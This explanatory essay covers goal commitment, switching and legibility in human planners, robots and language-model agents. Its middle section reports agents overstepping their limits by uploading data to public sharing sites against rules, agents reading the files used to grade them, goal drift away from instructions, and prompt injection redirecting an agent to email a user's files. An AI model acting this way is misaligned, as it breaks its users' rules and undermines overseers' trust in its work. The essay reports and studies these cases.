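In the third experiment, twenty students played a game resembling Pac-Man, in which they ate dots. There were always two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared and the other stayed where it was. A player who had planned to eat the remaining dot next would have to revise that plan to go for the new one. Cheng and colleagues use the term temporal leap for committing to a later goal before reaching the current one.

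When the dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57% of the time (odds of about 1.34 to 1). They also set off towards it sooner, after an average of 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new dot. Players still chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was the farther one by five steps.

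Players therefore usually took the nearer dot, with a modest preference for the one they had probably planned to eat. But the old dot had been on the screen longer, and players needed a moment to notice where the new one had appeared, which could explain some of the difference in speed and perhaps some of the preference.

### Why people stick to a choice

Cheng and colleagues consider whether people commit simply to avoid the effort of planning again. This could explain why people returned to their original restaurant after the push, but it is less convincing for the crossroads, where they had to work out which path kept both restaurants within reach before they could prefer or avoid it. The first grid also had no barriers, so planning a new route should have been easy.

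Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, tested the idea more directly by pausing the game after each drift. With a pause of two or five seconds, only 30% of participants kept to their original restaurant after the deliberate push, compared with 70% when the game continued immediately. The fall is large, though these groups had only 20 people each because the researchers were still collecting data. Much of what looks like loyalty to a goal may be people pressing the next key before they have thought again. Still, some participants kept to their original restaurant even after a five-second pause, which the model would never do.

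In the same research, company made people more persistent. When an assistant sat some distance behind the participant, supposedly in case the computer needed attention, 86% kept to their original choice, a borderline result (*p* = 0.054). When participants believed that another person was playing independently on the same map, 88% did, a significant increase (*p* = 0.027). People may commit more strongly when they think someone can see what they are doing.

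### Does commitment help the observer?

The experiments in *Intention beyond desire* measured how people act, with a computer program rather than human observers using inverse planning to infer their destinations. In the laboratory version of the crossroads task, the program identified the destination sooner from human paths than from the model's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment makes people more predictable to others, but acknowledge that they did not design the study to test their explanation.

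Commitment should help because an agent that rarely swaps goals is easier to predict. Suppose the agent on a line from earlier, which steps towards its goal 98.2% of the time, has just gone right three times. If it has a 10% chance of swapping goals at each step, an observer who knows this can be about 88% sure that the next step will also be to the right. If the chance of a swap is 1%, she can be 97% sure. The gap widens as she looks farther ahead. She can be only 66% sure that the fifth step from now will be to the right if the chance of a swap is 10%, but 94% sure if it is 1%.

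In an earlier conference paper, *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did test human observers. Their model at first plans its steps to maximise its reward from both destinations. After each step, it applies inverse planning to its own movements to estimate the probability that an observer would assign to each destination. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 8 percentage points, it commits to a destination picked at random, weighted by those probabilities. From then on it ignores the reward from the other destination and favours squares that it would be likely to enter only if it were heading for the chosen one.

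Sixty people watched recorded paths and rated at several points how confident they were about the destination. A third saw paths by human players, a third saw paths by the committing model, and a third saw paths by the reward-maximising model. The difference between the groups was clearest after eight steps, when observers gave the true destination an average rating equivalent to a probability of 0.73 for human players, 0.75 for the committing model, and 0.66 for the reward-maximising model.

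This supports the suggestion, though the improvement was moderate. The committing model was also built partly to make its destination obvious, so its score doesn't show what persistence alone would achieve. Observers were asked where the character was going and did not report whether it seemed erratic, purposeful or broken, so the study doesn't establish whether commitment makes a character seem less incoherent.

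### Bold and cautious agents

A designer who wants an agent to commit has to decide how often it should reconsider. A cautious agent reconsiders at every step, while a bold one acts for many steps before checking whether its goal still makes sense. Which does better depends on how quickly the world changes and how long the agent takes to think.

Suppose that an agent takes *k* steps between checks and that each check takes as long as *c* steps. After every step there is a probability *q* that its goal becomes pointless, for example because someone else has collected the parcel it was going to fetch. Anything it does after that is wasted until the next check, when it finds a new goal. The share of its time that it spends usefully is then

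[1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1)] / (*k* + *c*)

The first step after a check is always useful, but each later step is useful only if the goal still holds after the steps before it. The table compares a cautious agent with a bold one that checks every ten steps.

| Chance per step that the goal becomes pointless | Length of a check | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
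| 1% | 1 step | 50% | 87% |
| 30% | 1 step | 50% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.1 steps | 91% | 95% |
| 30% | 0.1 steps | 91% | 32% |

The bold agent does better when goals last a long time, and its advantage is large only if checking is slow. When goals change quickly, it spends most of its time on errands that no longer matter. The best policy is often in between. In the second row, an agent that checked every two steps would spend 57% of its time usefully, more than either of the other two agents.

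An agent can also reconsider when it notices a sign that something has changed, such as a message that the parcel has gone. Bratman recommends something similar for people. This works well if the important changes are easy to detect, but if the parcel disappears without a message, the agent may never find out.

A cautious agent, which re-decides at every step, can dither when the scores of its activities are close or unreliable. If one activity is clearly better than the others, the agent can re-decide every time and still make the same choice. A cautious agent needs a switching margin more than a bold one does, because it has many more opportunities to switch.

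### Stubbornness and instructions

A committed agent can also be annoying. It may walk past an empty parking space because it has already chosen one farther away, or finish tidying a room that somebody is about to redecorate. An observer who knows about the redecoration might think the agent is stubborn or has failed to notice. In the restaurant experiment, people wasted two steps, but an agent that persisted in the same way with a large job could waste hours.

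Whether persistence helps also depends on whether it prevents switches caused by noise or switches to a better activity. Suppose a household robot can shelve books or dust, and both jobs are equally worthwhile. It estimates the value of each afresh at every step, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the robot always follows the higher estimate, it will switch on about half of its steps, even though neither job is better. If it switches only when the other job's estimate is more than 3 points higher, it will switch on 1.7% of steps. If dusting becomes 5 points more valuable while the robot is shelving, this rule still gives it a 92% chance of switching at the next step.

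Suppose the robot is shelving books and its owner asks it to dust. If the programmer has set the robot to respond by adding 2 points to the value of dusting, it has only a 24% chance of switching at each step. Its owner will wait about four steps on average, and may repeat herself or conclude that it can't hear. The margin applies to her request as if it were just another small fluctuation in the robot's preferences.

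Blumberg avoids some of this confusion by treating outside control and persistence as separate problems. In his example, a virtual Lassie is ignoring a child, or distracting her from an important part of the story. A director could make the dog more eager to play, which makes it more likely to pay attention to the child but doesn't guarantee it. Or the director could tell it to go to a tree and lie down. In Blumberg's system, a director can influence a creature's movements, activities and motives, or change its surroundings.

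For the household robot, the simplest solution is to let an instruction replace the current goal without being compared with it. The margin then also helps after the switch, because it stops the robot from going back to the books as soon as it rates them higher than the new task. The robot need not switch instantly, however. If it is carrying a tray of glasses when someone calls it to the door, it should put the tray down first.

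## Why language-model agents change activity without visible cause

On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic released a version of its language model Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). A companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, mentioned errors Claude made while staff were recording demonstrations. In one, Claude suddenly left a coding demonstration and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. In another, it accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage.

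Futurism reported that a video of the Yellowstone episode shows Claude opening Google and browsing the photographs, and joked that a human employee who did this would be bored. Anthropic called the errors amusing and gave no cause. Its post doesn't describe what was on the screen before the switch, what the model had written about its next step, or whether it went back to the code. There is therefore no more evidence for boredom than for a stray click or a distracting link.

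The episode involved an older version of Claude that scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. Anthropic described that version's computer use as slow and often error-prone. The episode is weak evidence of how often today's agents stray from their tasks, but the basic way such agents work has not changed.

### The loop

A language-model agent consists of a language model and a harness (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The harness is ordinary computer code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of the work.

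The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: its standing instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this and writes its reasoning and an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes the next step. This cycle repeats until the job is finished or something stops it.

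The model retains nothing from one step to the next except what is in the context, so it chooses what to do afresh at each step, like an animal that always acts on whichever need is greatest at that moment. However, the record of its earlier steps gives it a reason to continue what it was doing.

Several things in this loop can cause a switch. A web page may distract the agent from its task. An action may fail, so the agent has to find another way. The harness may drop an important part of the context. The model also generates its words partly at random, and it may be pursuing an intermediate aim that the user doesn't know about.

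### Detours and errands

When an action fails, the agent's next step often looks like a new activity. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a list of references. It noticed that three of the 27 entries had generic titles and odd identification numbers, so it searched for the titles in Crossref, a database of publications, and found no clear match. It then tried two ordinary search engines, but its program couldn't extract any titles from the results. Next it ran a script to search Google Scholar, but the script failed because some software was missing. Finally, it reported the three entries as fabricated, and its answer passed all nine tests.

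All the searches served one subgoal, which was to check the suspicious entries against an outside source. A user who saw only the commands would see the agent try one thing after another without finishing any of them. To see the searches as a single activity, the user would need to know that each one had failed.

People also change their approach when something fails, but they may give more clues. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents showed fewer corrective, help-seeking and recovery behaviours than people doing the same computer tasks. A person might undo a step or open a help page before trying something else. An agent that skips this may appear to change approach more abruptly, though the study did not examine how the behaviour looks to observers.

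Some subgoals are much harder to guess. In September 2026, OpenAI began disclosing cases in which its agents did things they should not have done. In one case, summarised by Bühler and colleagues, an agent retrieved the correct data, saved it on the local machine, and then uploaded it to a public text-sharing website. It did this to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. To an observer who doesn't know that subgoal, the upload looks senseless, because the agent already had the data.

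The upload was a subgoal, but the agent wasn't authorised to publish the data. The link was also a poor citation because it led to the agent's own copy and didn't show where the data came from. A supervisor who correctly guessed the errand should still have stopped the agent, even though an errand seemed a good reason to wait earlier.

In another of OpenAI's cases, several agents building a spreadsheet together had to use only local files. A fault in their environment kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site, again breaking a rule in response to their immediate situation.

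Bühler and colleagues also measured how often agents do things their task doesn't call for. They ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and recorded the agent's commands, files and network connections from the outside. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. In 7% of cases, the agent read the files used to grade its work, which has an obvious purpose but isn't what the user wanted.

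### Drifting to another goal

An agent can also move away from the goal its user gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They had agents manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, while news articles and emails encouraged a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without directly telling the agents to switch. The two goals called for buying different shares, so the agents' purchases showed which goal they were pursuing.

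The researchers scored drift by comparing each agent's run under pressure with a baseline run without it. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Saving money when it should have invested also counted as drift, so a high score doesn't always mean the agent had adopted the competing goal.

"Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents" reports tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 trading quarters. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was cutting emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting code, then kept almost perfectly to its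 goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

In another version of the experiment, the agent had instructions to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other. The longer an agent spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly copy patterns in their context as it grows. A long record of buying profitable shares makes another purchase more likely, even after the reason for buying them is gone.

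Newer models resist the same kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trading simulation, with profit as the goal. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps. GPT-4o mini did drift under the same instructions.

The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps of drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

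Someone who watched only the trades could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model had made a mistake. GPT-5.1 was right to sell the agent's low-emission shares and buy profitable ones when it took over, but the switch would look abrupt. Qwen3-235B went on buying the wrong shares when it took over, so the observer would notice nothing.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions after 15 steps, without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new one, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did.

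These experiments used only ten runs per condition, and a similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of taking over another model's record depends heavily on the setting. Developers have since released newer models. The results show that a long record can lead an agent to depart from its instructions, but not how strong this effect would be in the best current agents.

A web page can suddenly change an agent's goal. Anthropic warned that its computer-using Claude might follow malicious instructions it read on the screen, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that was comparing hotel prices might start emailing its user's files to a stranger. It would then be pursuing the attacker's goal, perhaps very competently, and its user should stop it at once.

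### Missing context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. On a long job, the harness may therefore drop the oldest part of the context or replace it with a summary.

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her photographs but leave the wedding folder alone. Two hours later, the harness summarises the conversation and omits the exception, so the agent starts rearranging the wedding folder. The agent's choice is sensible given the text it can read. The error is in the summary, and the user can restore the exception by stopping the agent and repeating the instruction.

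Smaller gaps in what an agent sees can also change what it does. In the run with the fabricated references, the harness cut off a long output, so the agent listed only the titles instead. Early versions of Claude saw the screen as a series of still pictures and could miss a notification that appeared between two of them. If the notification was about a file that had failed to save, the agent's next steps might look careless to a user who had read it.

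### Switches that start by chance

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, using the same softmax formula as the earlier models of how agents choose actions. It then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Two runs with identical context can therefore produce different results.

Even a small chance of starting something irrelevant at each step adds up over a long job. If the chance is 1%, the probability that an agent does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance is 0.1%, the probability is about 10%.

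In the line example, a random slip lasted for one step, but a language-model agent's slip becomes part of its context and can affect everything that follows. If the agent opens a page of photographs by chance, the model will read that page at the next step, and opening another photograph may then be a likely continuation. The new activity would begin by chance and continue because of the context. This may be what happened in the Yellowstone episode, but Anthropic's account doesn't confirm it.

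An engineer who has saved the context can check whether a switch was random by running the same step many times. If the agent leaves its task in one run out of 50, the switch was probably random. If it leaves in 45, something in the context is causing the switch.

### Switching between lines of thought

Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, and they can change approach many times along the way. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, using hard maths and science questions. They had another model split the reasoning at each change of approach, often signalled by a word such as "alternatively".

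On problems from a 2024 maths competition, wrong answers were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. In one wrong answer, QwQ went through 25 lines of thought. The first could have led to the solution, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens and used about 7,270 more on other ideas before guessing.

The difference doesn't show that switching causes wrong answers. The models also switched more on harder problems, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway. Anyone who doesn't know how to solve a problem may try many approaches.

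Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have worked. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one that the judges considered promising. But on examples with known outcomes, the judges mistook about 18% of the wrong approaches for right ones. If such mistakes are independent, the judges have an 87% chance of approving at least one of ten wrong approaches. This makes the 70% figure weak evidence that the models were abandoning good ideas.

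The researchers also tested the effect of making switches less likely. For the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, they lowered the scores of words like "alternatively" by 3, which divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20. This penalty works much like the margin that kept the hungry and thirsty creature from dithering.

| Model and questions | Switching words per answer | With the penalty | Correct answers | With the penalty |
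|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, competition maths | 16.1 | 13.9 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| QwQ, graduate-level science | 21.1 | 7.3 | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition maths | 13.8 | 5.7 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, so some of the switching had probably lowered it. But the largest improvement came with the smallest reduction in switching, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only one percentage point when its switching fell by more than half. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea had little effect. It still used 12.0 switching words per answer, and its accuracy fell slightly to 72.4%.

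These models date from around the start of 2025 and were answering questions without using tools. Their aim stayed the same, because each new approach was another attempt at the same problem. But when an agent changes its approach while reasoning, its actions could change abruptly, and a user who sees only the actions might think its goal has changed.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Suppose an agent does a job badly. It might make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

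error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the error that changes. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and approaches 1 if its errors are almost entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed. If the code fails a test in a fraction *f* of the runs, that test adds *f* to the error, made up of *f*² in squared bias and *f*(1 − *f*) in variance. The table applies this to three invented agents on a task with ten tests.

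| Agent | Average failures per run | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test in a tenth of runs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fails each test in half of runs | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The top two agents fail equally often, but only the first one's failures are predictable. The third agent fails five times as often as the second but has a lower incoherence score, so the score doesn't show how good an agent is.

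Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Long tasks tend to be harder, so they also compared different runs of the same task. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer runs, even though these were about as successful on average as the shorter ones.

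Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were somewhat less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

Averaging the answers from several runs reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory. An agent that acts in the world can seldom do this, because an action such as deleting a file can't be averaged across runs.

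Error-incoherence differs from what an observer sees in a single run. An agent that abandoned its code for photographs in every run, and so failed every test, would score 0, while an agent that worked steadily in every run but made a different mistake each time could score close to 1.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the researchers for blurring this distinction. It quotes a blog post about the research, which describes a hypothetical AI that neglects a nuclear power plant because French poetry distracts it. That would be a switch within one run, which the measure can't detect. The critic also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the results provide little evidence about far more capable systems.

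One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that they had not studied whether errors within a single run are related. A longer reply in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* apologises for the blog post but defends the research. It calls the effect of model size complex and the effect of task length extremely robust. The critic had already accepted that the paper could fairly report a result about task length.

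That result matters most for an agent on a long job. If much of the agent's error is inconsistent, running it again may produce a different mistake, and a user who saw one strange switch may never see it again. She then has little chance to learn what the switch means, as she could if it recurred like a courier's daily detour.

### Asking people which things are coherent

The idea behind *The Hot Mess of AI* came from an earlier essay by one of its researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who asked 14 scientists he knew to help test whether more intelligent things behave more coherently. Some of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, living creatures, well-known people and human organisations. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the participants what he expected to find.

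Within each category, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. The second group also considered the AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The participants were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They had to judge both how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. These can differ, since a person with a demanding job, three children and a vegetable garden has many goals but may pursue all of them well.

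The participants also ranked the entities from general knowledge, without watching any of them act, and the AI models dated from early 2023. So the survey can't show how coherent a current agent looks to someone supervising it.

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that intelligent things may seem incoherent because people can't follow their plans. He points out that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand fewer of its actions. If he is right, a more capable agent could look more erratic to its users even if it had a good reason for every step.

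## Planning actions so that observers can read them

Designers can make an agent less puzzling by having it consider observers while it plans. If there are several ways to do a job, it can choose one that observers will find easy to follow, even if another is slightly quicker.

Predictability, legibility and explicability are the main measures of how easy an agent is to follow. To use them, an agent has to estimate what an observer would expect of it or infer from its actions, usually by applying inverse planning to itself.

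### Predictable motion and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict. Predictability is how well an agent's actions match what an observer who knows its goal expects. Legibility is how early and confidently an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the agent's actions. Designers had tended to assume that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear.

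Handwriting can be predictable without being legible. A woman's friends would expect a hasty scrawl in her diary, but a stranger might not be able to read it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both ideas into formulas. They assume that the observer expects the agent to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. The likeliest path to a known goal is then the cheapest one, and other paths become less predictable as their cost rises:

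predictability = exp(−cost of the path)

For legibility, the observer has to infer the goal from the part of the path she has seen. She considers how much of a detour it would be for each possible goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour is the length of the path so far, plus the length of the shortest route from the agent's current position to the goal, minus the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal. It is zero if the agent is still on a shortest route.

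A legible path makes the true goal likely as soon as possible. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the probability of the true goal over the whole path and give more weight to the early part. For a path of *T* separate steps, this is

legibility = Σ P(true goal | path up to step *t*) × (*T* − *t*) / Σ (*T* − *t*)

An agent that reveals its goal only on arrival gets a low score, because the last step has no weight.

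### Two paths across a grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on an open grid and can move one square up, down, left or right. Goal A is at (4, 2) and goal B is at (4, −2). The agent's goal is A, but the observer thinks A and B are equally likely. She expects it to choose its steps by the softmax formula from earlier, with *β* = 2.

A step to the right brings the agent equally close to both goals, so she learns nothing about its goal. A step up brings it closer to A and farther from B. An agent going to A would step up first 49.1% of the time, and an agent going to B only 0.9%. After one step up, the probability of A is therefore 0.491 / (0.491 + 0.009), or about 98%.

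| Step | Right first | Probability of A | Up first | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 50% | Up | 98.2% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | Up | 99.97% |
| 3 | Right | 50% | Right | 99.98% |
| 4 | Right | 50% | Right | 99.99% |
| 5 | Up | 98.2% | Right | over 99.99% |
| 6 | Up | 99.97% | Right | over 99.99% |

The legibility score is 0.53 for going right first and 0.99 for going up first. Both paths take six steps, so the agent can make its goal clear without taking a longer path. A planner that minimizes only path length would choose between them arbitrarily.

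The clearer path is often longer. Suppose walls now run along both sides of the middle row from the starting square to (3, 0). The agent can leave the row either at the far end, where it turns up to A or down to B, or at (−1, 0), one step back from the start. The direct route still takes six steps, and the observer still learns nothing until the fifth.

If the agent steps back, then goes up two squares and right five, it needs eight steps. The step back fits both goals equally badly, but after the next step, the observer is 98% sure of A. The agent has made its goal clear three steps earlier by walking two steps farther. The extra steps may be worthwhile if a colleague is waiting to see which way the agent will go, but they are wasted if nobody is watching.

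The detour also lowers the predictability score by a factor of e², or about 7. The clearer path begins with a step back, which looks like a mistake because the observer would give it a probability of only 1.8%, whichever goal she has in mind.

### How people responded to legible motion

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their formulas on people by filming a reach for one of two objects that stood close together. In the predictable version the hand went straight to the object, while in the legible version it first swung out to the side, away from the other object. The formulas produced this wider curve without anyone programming the robot to exaggerate. The films showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person with their head out of the picture.

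The experiment involved 432 people recruited online. Some, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the film matched it on a scale of 1 to 7. On average, they rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher. But the straight reach scored higher only for the dot and the person, and the evidence for the person is doubtful because the printed *p* value of 0.28, which may be a misprint, would not be significant. For HERB, the curved reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the straight one.

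Other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the film as soon as they thought they knew it. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored zero. The average score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The curve helped, but the effect was small, and it was weakest when a person did the reaching.

### Too much exaggeration

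In the model, a dot moving towards the right-hand goal can always become more legible by swinging farther to the right. But if it swings too far, people may decide that it has some other goal or is malfunctioning.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path. They compared the straight path with six curved ones, whose caps doubled each time from 10 to 320 in the model's own units. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose significantly up to a cap of 40, where it was highest.

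Legibility didn't fall significantly at higher ceilings either, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. With the widest curve, however, people mostly answered very early or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing. The researchers then showed only the first half of a path to 90 people, who were more confident and more often right with a ceiling of 40 than with either the straight path or a ceiling of 320. With a ceiling of 320, people were also much more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal (*p* < 0.001).

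An agent that tries too hard to signal its goal may look as if it has none, much as the students who watched an agent waver between apples and pears began to doubt that it wanted either.

Exaggerating a movement sometimes doesn't help. If there are three goals in a row and the agent is heading for the middle one, swinging to either side would suggest the goal on that side, so the straight path is the most legible.

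### Explicable plans

Someone watching a robot cross a room probably expects it to take a short path. There is no such simple rule for what she expects during a longer job with many kinds of action. She may also be wrong about what the robot can do or what is difficult for it.

Explicability is how close an agent's plan is to the plan the observer would expect of that agent. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the robot choose the plan that minimises

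cost of the plan + *α* × distance from the expected plan

The weight *α* (alpha) sets how much extra time the robot will spend to meet the observer's expectations. Suppose a delivery robot can take a laptop and a cup of coffee together in 6 minutes or separately in 10. The observer expects two trips, and the distance between the plans is 0.5. The robot should then make two trips if *α* is more than 8.

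The robot can't look up which plan the observer expects. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use a measure that people can supply directly. An observer goes through the plan and says which task each action belongs to:

explicability = number of actions she can assign to a task / number of all actions

In one example, a rover has to store a sample and photograph two places. It loads the sample, and the observer expects it to drive to the storage area. It drives elsewhere, which she can explain by supposing that it is going to take a photograph. Then it drives back, and she can't assign this step to any task, because the rover seems to be going back and forth for no reason. Dithering therefore lowers the score directly.

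Another way to measure distance is to compare the plans themselves. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) combines three comparisons: whether the plans contain the same actions, whether the actions depend on one another in the same way, and whether the plans pass through the same situations. One comparison wouldn't be enough. For example, a car that changes lanes and then indicates performs the same actions as a car that indicates first, but in an order that alarms other drivers.

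A plan can also differ from the expected one without seeming odd. If there are two equally short ways to the storeroom, an observer who expects one will probably not object to the other. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) allows for this by counting a plan as explicable if, by the observer's own estimate, it costs about as much as the expected plan.

### Tests of explicable plans

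Zhang and colleagues had a robot build towers from blocks. Some blocks took more effort to lift because they were heavy, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, the plan that took the least effort was to leave a heavy block where it was and move two light ones on top of it. To someone who didn't know about the weight, this looked like unnecessary work.

Thirteen people watched films of eight problems. They could connect 77.8% of the actions in the most efficient plans with building the tower, compared with 97.3% in the plans chosen for explicability. They rated the efficient plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable plans 9.65. The benefit would presumably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked problems where the most efficient plan was likely to look strange.

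In a separate simulation, a rover planned its work so that an observer could guess its next task. It took 24.6 steps on average instead of 23.1, a modest increase.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car. Ten people judged each action in its plans, and on all 13 test problems they found a larger share of actions explicable when the car had planned its actions to be explicable. The explicable plan was as efficient as the best possible plan in six of the problems and less efficient in the other seven.

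They also tested a delivery robot on eight problems with nine people. The explicable plans scored higher again, but required extra trips because the robot carried drinks and electronic devices separately. People may simply have preferred a robot that doesn't risk spilling coffee on a laptop. In *Explicability?*, a survey of this research, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) warn that such experiments can easily confuse what people want with what they expect.

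### How the measures relate

Chakraborti and colleagues sort the measures by what the observer already knows. Legibility matters when she doesn't know the goal, because a legible plan narrows down the possible goals. Explicability and predictability apply when she knows the goal. A plan is explicable if it is one she would have expected, and predictable if she can tell which of the possible plans the agent is carrying out.

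This sense of predictability differs slightly from the one in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, where any efficient path scores well. The open grid has 15 shortest paths to A. All are explicable, but an observer who knows the goal still can't tell which one the agent will take. If the agent goes up first, 5 remain possible, and if it goes right first, 10 do. Here the more legible first step, going up, also makes the rest of the path easier to predict.

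A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes a roundabout route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. After its first move, an observer can tell exactly how it will continue, but if she hasn't thought about the arm, she won't know why it didn't go straight.

As the agent continues, an observer may come to understand a step that made no sense to her, or stop understanding a plan that had looked sensible. Legibility is most useful while the agent is still working, because the result often shows what the goal was.

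Zhang and colleagues' labels mix some of these ideas. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that someone may be able to say what each action is for without having expected the plan. For example, if a robot fetches four forks one at a time, every trip clearly helps set the table, but most people would expect the robot to carry all four at once.

### Making a switch readable

The experiments above didn't show people an agent that drops one activity for another, so what follows is inferred from the definitions of the measures. A switch is legible if it reveals the new goal early, predictable if it comes when the observer expects a change, and explicable if it fits what the observer thinks the agent can and should do.

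Making a new goal obvious doesn't necessarily make an agent look coherent. If the robot that lays a table and vacuums the hall puts down the second fork, picks up the vacuum hose and drives straight to the hall, the switch is very legible, because its owner knows at once what it is going to do. But she didn't expect it to stop laying the table at that point, and may not see why it didn't finish first.

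If the robot sets out all four forks and then drives to the kitchen, the switch is predictable and explicable but not very legible, because an observer can't tell whether the robot is going for knives or glasses. If it is going for knives, it could make that clearer by approaching the cutlery drawer from the side away from the glasses, as long as the detour isn't too long.

Sometimes an agent shouldn't wait for a predictable moment to switch. If milk is boiling over, a robot laying the table should leave even if it has only put out two forks. Explicability, or how well a plan matches what an observer expects, can also be a bad guide. Suppose the robot detects smoke, and its owner doesn't know it can. She expects it to carry on laying the table, and a robot that put enough weight on her expectations would do so. It would be better to leave and tell her why.

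Signalling one goal early also makes a later switch harder. On the open grid, an agent that goes up twice towards A and then switches to B needs 8 more steps, or 10 in all. If it had gone right twice instead, it would need only 4 more, or 6 in all.

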